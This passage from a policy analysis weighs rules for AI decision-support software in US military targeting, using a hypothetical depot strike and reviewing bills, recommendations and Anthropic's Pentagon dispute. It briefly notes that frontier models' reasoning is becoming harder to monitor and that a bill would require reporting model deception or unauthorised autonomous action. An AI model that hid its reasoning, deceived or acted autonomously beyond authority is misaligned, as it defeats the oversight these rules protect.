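Legislators and the Pentagon could extend the rules by amending the directive, writing a separate policy for decision support, regulating systems according to their consequences regardless of the technology, or strengthening the targeting procedure. They could also combine these approaches.

In a 2026 memo by Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways, IAPS recommends amending the directive to require that a named person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. Operators would have to review each of these targets carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and the system would have to log its work and keep a readable trace of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare.

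In the depot case, the memo's rule on repeated review has the best chance of saving the clinic, because several people would have looked at the yard before the commander did. But spending 30 minutes on each of 100 targets at each of the four stages (development, weapon matching, approval and execution) would take 200 hours of work, or ten hours each for 20 people. And if all the reviewers read the same folder, they would all miss the clinic, so the rule needs to require fresh evidence in at least one stage.

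Reasoning traces would have helped less, because most of the depot errors came from old records, a missing feed and a threshold, and a language model wrote only the final briefing. The traces may also be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. IAPS anticipates part of this problem by proposing purchasing standards that could require suppliers to provide faithful traces and to declare where nobody can interpret the system.

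The memo's other recommendations are better training for operators, commanders and technical staff, and more spending on reliability and security, including a pilot data centre protected against tampering. These would be worthwhile whatever happens to the directive.

An amendment to the rules would use procedures that program offices already know. But it would have to create a category for advisory software and require monitoring of that software's data inputs, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the senior review that requires such monitoring.

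The Pentagon is already reconsidering how it defines autonomy. Tan argues that the definitions need no overhaul, but also mentions weapons that count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Such cases are a reason to classify weapons by what they can do, as the chair of the Geneva talks did. This would matter for systems in which software sends targets straight to a gun and an administrator can switch off human approval.

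Moving the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would make no difference to the depot strike, because the software involved belongs to neither category. A review confined to those definitions could also delay a remedy. If the Pentagon finished the review before Congress passed the House provision, officials would have to reopen a policy they had just completed.

### Three other kinds of rule

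A separate policy could address advice specifically. It might require the commander's screen to show the age of each record and list relevant sources the system does not use. It might also require planning tools to always offer the option of waiting. In the depot case, the commander would then have seen that the building data predated the clinic, and could have chosen to watch the yard for a day. The House text allows this approach because it requires the Pentagon to revise the directive and to write other policies where appropriate.

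Two policies would cover software that connects to a weapon, and a program office would have a strong incentive to choose the less strict one. The simplest solution would be to apply both whenever software can send a target or a fire order directly to a weapon.

Regulating software by the consequences of its use avoids some of that trouble. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into more military operations, rather than autonomy itself. A rule based on consequences could go further and apply whether or not the software uses AI. It would cover a spreadsheet that estimates collateral damage, which the House's phrase "AI-enabled" might not.

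The categories would have to depend on what a tool does rather than on the harm it predicts in a particular case. Otherwise the depot strike would count as low-consequence, because the faulty tool had predicted almost no deaths.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill contains a possible standard for the high-consequence category. It would let the Secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The same test would be reasonable for targeting software but not sufficient, because it doesn't account for how many more targets the army might strike.

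A stricter targeting procedure would have helped most directly in the depot case. Suppose the rules for planned strikes had required a recent image, a check of current hospital and school lists, and an analyst assigned to look for reasons not to attack. The analyst would have had a good chance of noticing the door and the parked cars, and the check would have found the clinic on the ministry's list. These requirements would have helped whether software or a person had nominated the yard.

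The work is probably manageable for targets that staff prepare in advance. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Four analysts working ten-hour days could finish in about two weeks, but finishing in one day would take 50 analysts. Dynamic targets would need a shorter check, and troops under fire may have no time for one.

This kind of procedure catches mistakes one at a time. It does not reveal that a classifier performs badly in a new region, and if the software produces more targets than expected, staff will be under pressure to skip steps. The procedure also depends on staff whose jobs the Pentagon has been cutting. Just Security notes that Kelly's bill would require a civilian-harm office within the Pentagon's policy staff but does not connect that office to the rules on AI. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of a tool's effect on civilians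 before deployment.

The best combination for the depot would be to require that planned targets be checked again and to set testing rules for every tool that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm. The checks could start immediately, but the testing rules would take longer to write and more people to enforce.

### Objections to wider rules

**The House wording is broad.** "Materially influence" could cover a weather forecast, since cloud over a target may determine when aircraft attack and which weapon they carry. "Support" is even broader, because a forecast supports the decision whether or not it changes anything. A cautious lawyer might then send maintenance schedules and fuel planning for review as well.

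The text covers only AI-enabled systems whose intended purpose is to support or influence operational decisions associated with force. A general forecast that pilots happen to read would probably not be covered. A forecasting tool built into strike planning might be, but the Pentagon could put it in the lowest category and require very little of it.

A list of functions would be even clearer. The strict rules could apply to software that nominates or ranks targets, estimates civilian harm, recommends a weapon, or summarises the evidence for the person who approves the strike. Without the last item, the language model that left out the analyst's note in the depot case might be classed as an office tool.

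**Approval could delay tools that protect civilians.** Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He expects the hard part to be loosening the controls promptly as the technology improves.

This objection is serious. Suppose a tool that compares target folders with recent images would prevent ten wrongful strikes a month. A three-month approval process would then allow 30 wrongful strikes that the tool would have prevented. But if a tool for finding new targets would add 20 wrongful strikes a month, the same delay would prevent 60. These numbers are invented, but the two tools probably should not go through the same approval process.

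The Pentagon could let software that only issues warnings or removes targets enter service provisionally, alongside the existing checks. The House text could accommodate this because it provides for temporary use and quick fielding after changes. Even warning software needs to be tested for what it misses, because some staff were reportedly reassured when Maven gave no warning about Minab. Funding is also an obstacle, and faster approval would not remove it. A separate Just Security article on the Iran war describes AI that could strengthen civilian protection as underfunded and low in priority.

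**Rivals may not follow the same rules.** China and Russia have not endorsed even the voluntary declaration on military AI, and a force that checks every target may lose to one that does not. The concern is most serious against a strong opponent with mobile missile launchers, where a delay of minutes can let a launcher escape or fire.

Much of the proposed testing, though, happens before a war, so it would not slow forces down during one. Testing also has military value, because a strike on a misidentified target wastes a weapon and can kill friendly troops. A rival could also deceive or tamper with an untested system more easily. American forces already have a duty to verify targets, whatever the enemy does.

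The need to act quickly can justify a shorter check when a launcher is about to fire, but it is a much weaker reason when the target is a building that has been in a database for years. US forces in Somalia, and those that prepared the opening strikes on Iran, were not racing an opponent with comparable targeting software.

A more practical worry is that nobody will carry out the rules. The Senate text gives more work to an operational test office that has already lost most of its staff. The Coons–Reed bill would make a verification valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier updated its model every month and described each version as similar, one verification could cover 36 versions. The bill does require further tests after changes to a system, but those tests would need staff to run them.

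### Supplier terms as a substitute

AI companies can also try to limit military use through their contracts. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

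Anthropic did not seek to forbid the use of Claude to recommend targets. US forces reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran during the dispute. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, the depot strike would have complied with them, because a commander approved it. Anthropic drew much the same line as Directive 3000.09.

The Senate committee's draft contains similar limits. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons, tracking or profiling people in the United States, and applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Congress may therefore enact much of what Anthropic could not get by contract, but these bans would still not restrict AI that recommends targets.

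The courts have ruled on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but not on how the Pentagon may use AI. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026).

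The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning makes it much harder to rely on suppliers to police military AI, because a company can enforce a limit only if it keeps some control over its model, and the government can now treat that control as a reason to exclude the company.

One supplier's refusal also will not keep language models out of targeting if its competitors are willing to provide them. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI after the dispute. In a June 2026 court filing that Just Security quotes, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. Those workflows helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

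Suppliers would struggle to enforce a ban on target recommendations because much of the use is classified and they may not know what their models did, as after the Minab strike. The Senate bill would improve the flow of information from suppliers to the Pentagon. Under section 1634, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), large AI contractors would have to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. The section does not require the Pentagon to tell a supplier when its model has contributed to a wrongful strike.

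Contracts are more promising when the buyer sets the terms. Palantir has said that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility, but after the Minab strike it added a function that identifies them. The Pentagon could have required that function from the start, along with error rates, logs and a warning when a record is out of date. It can include those terms in its next contract without a new law.
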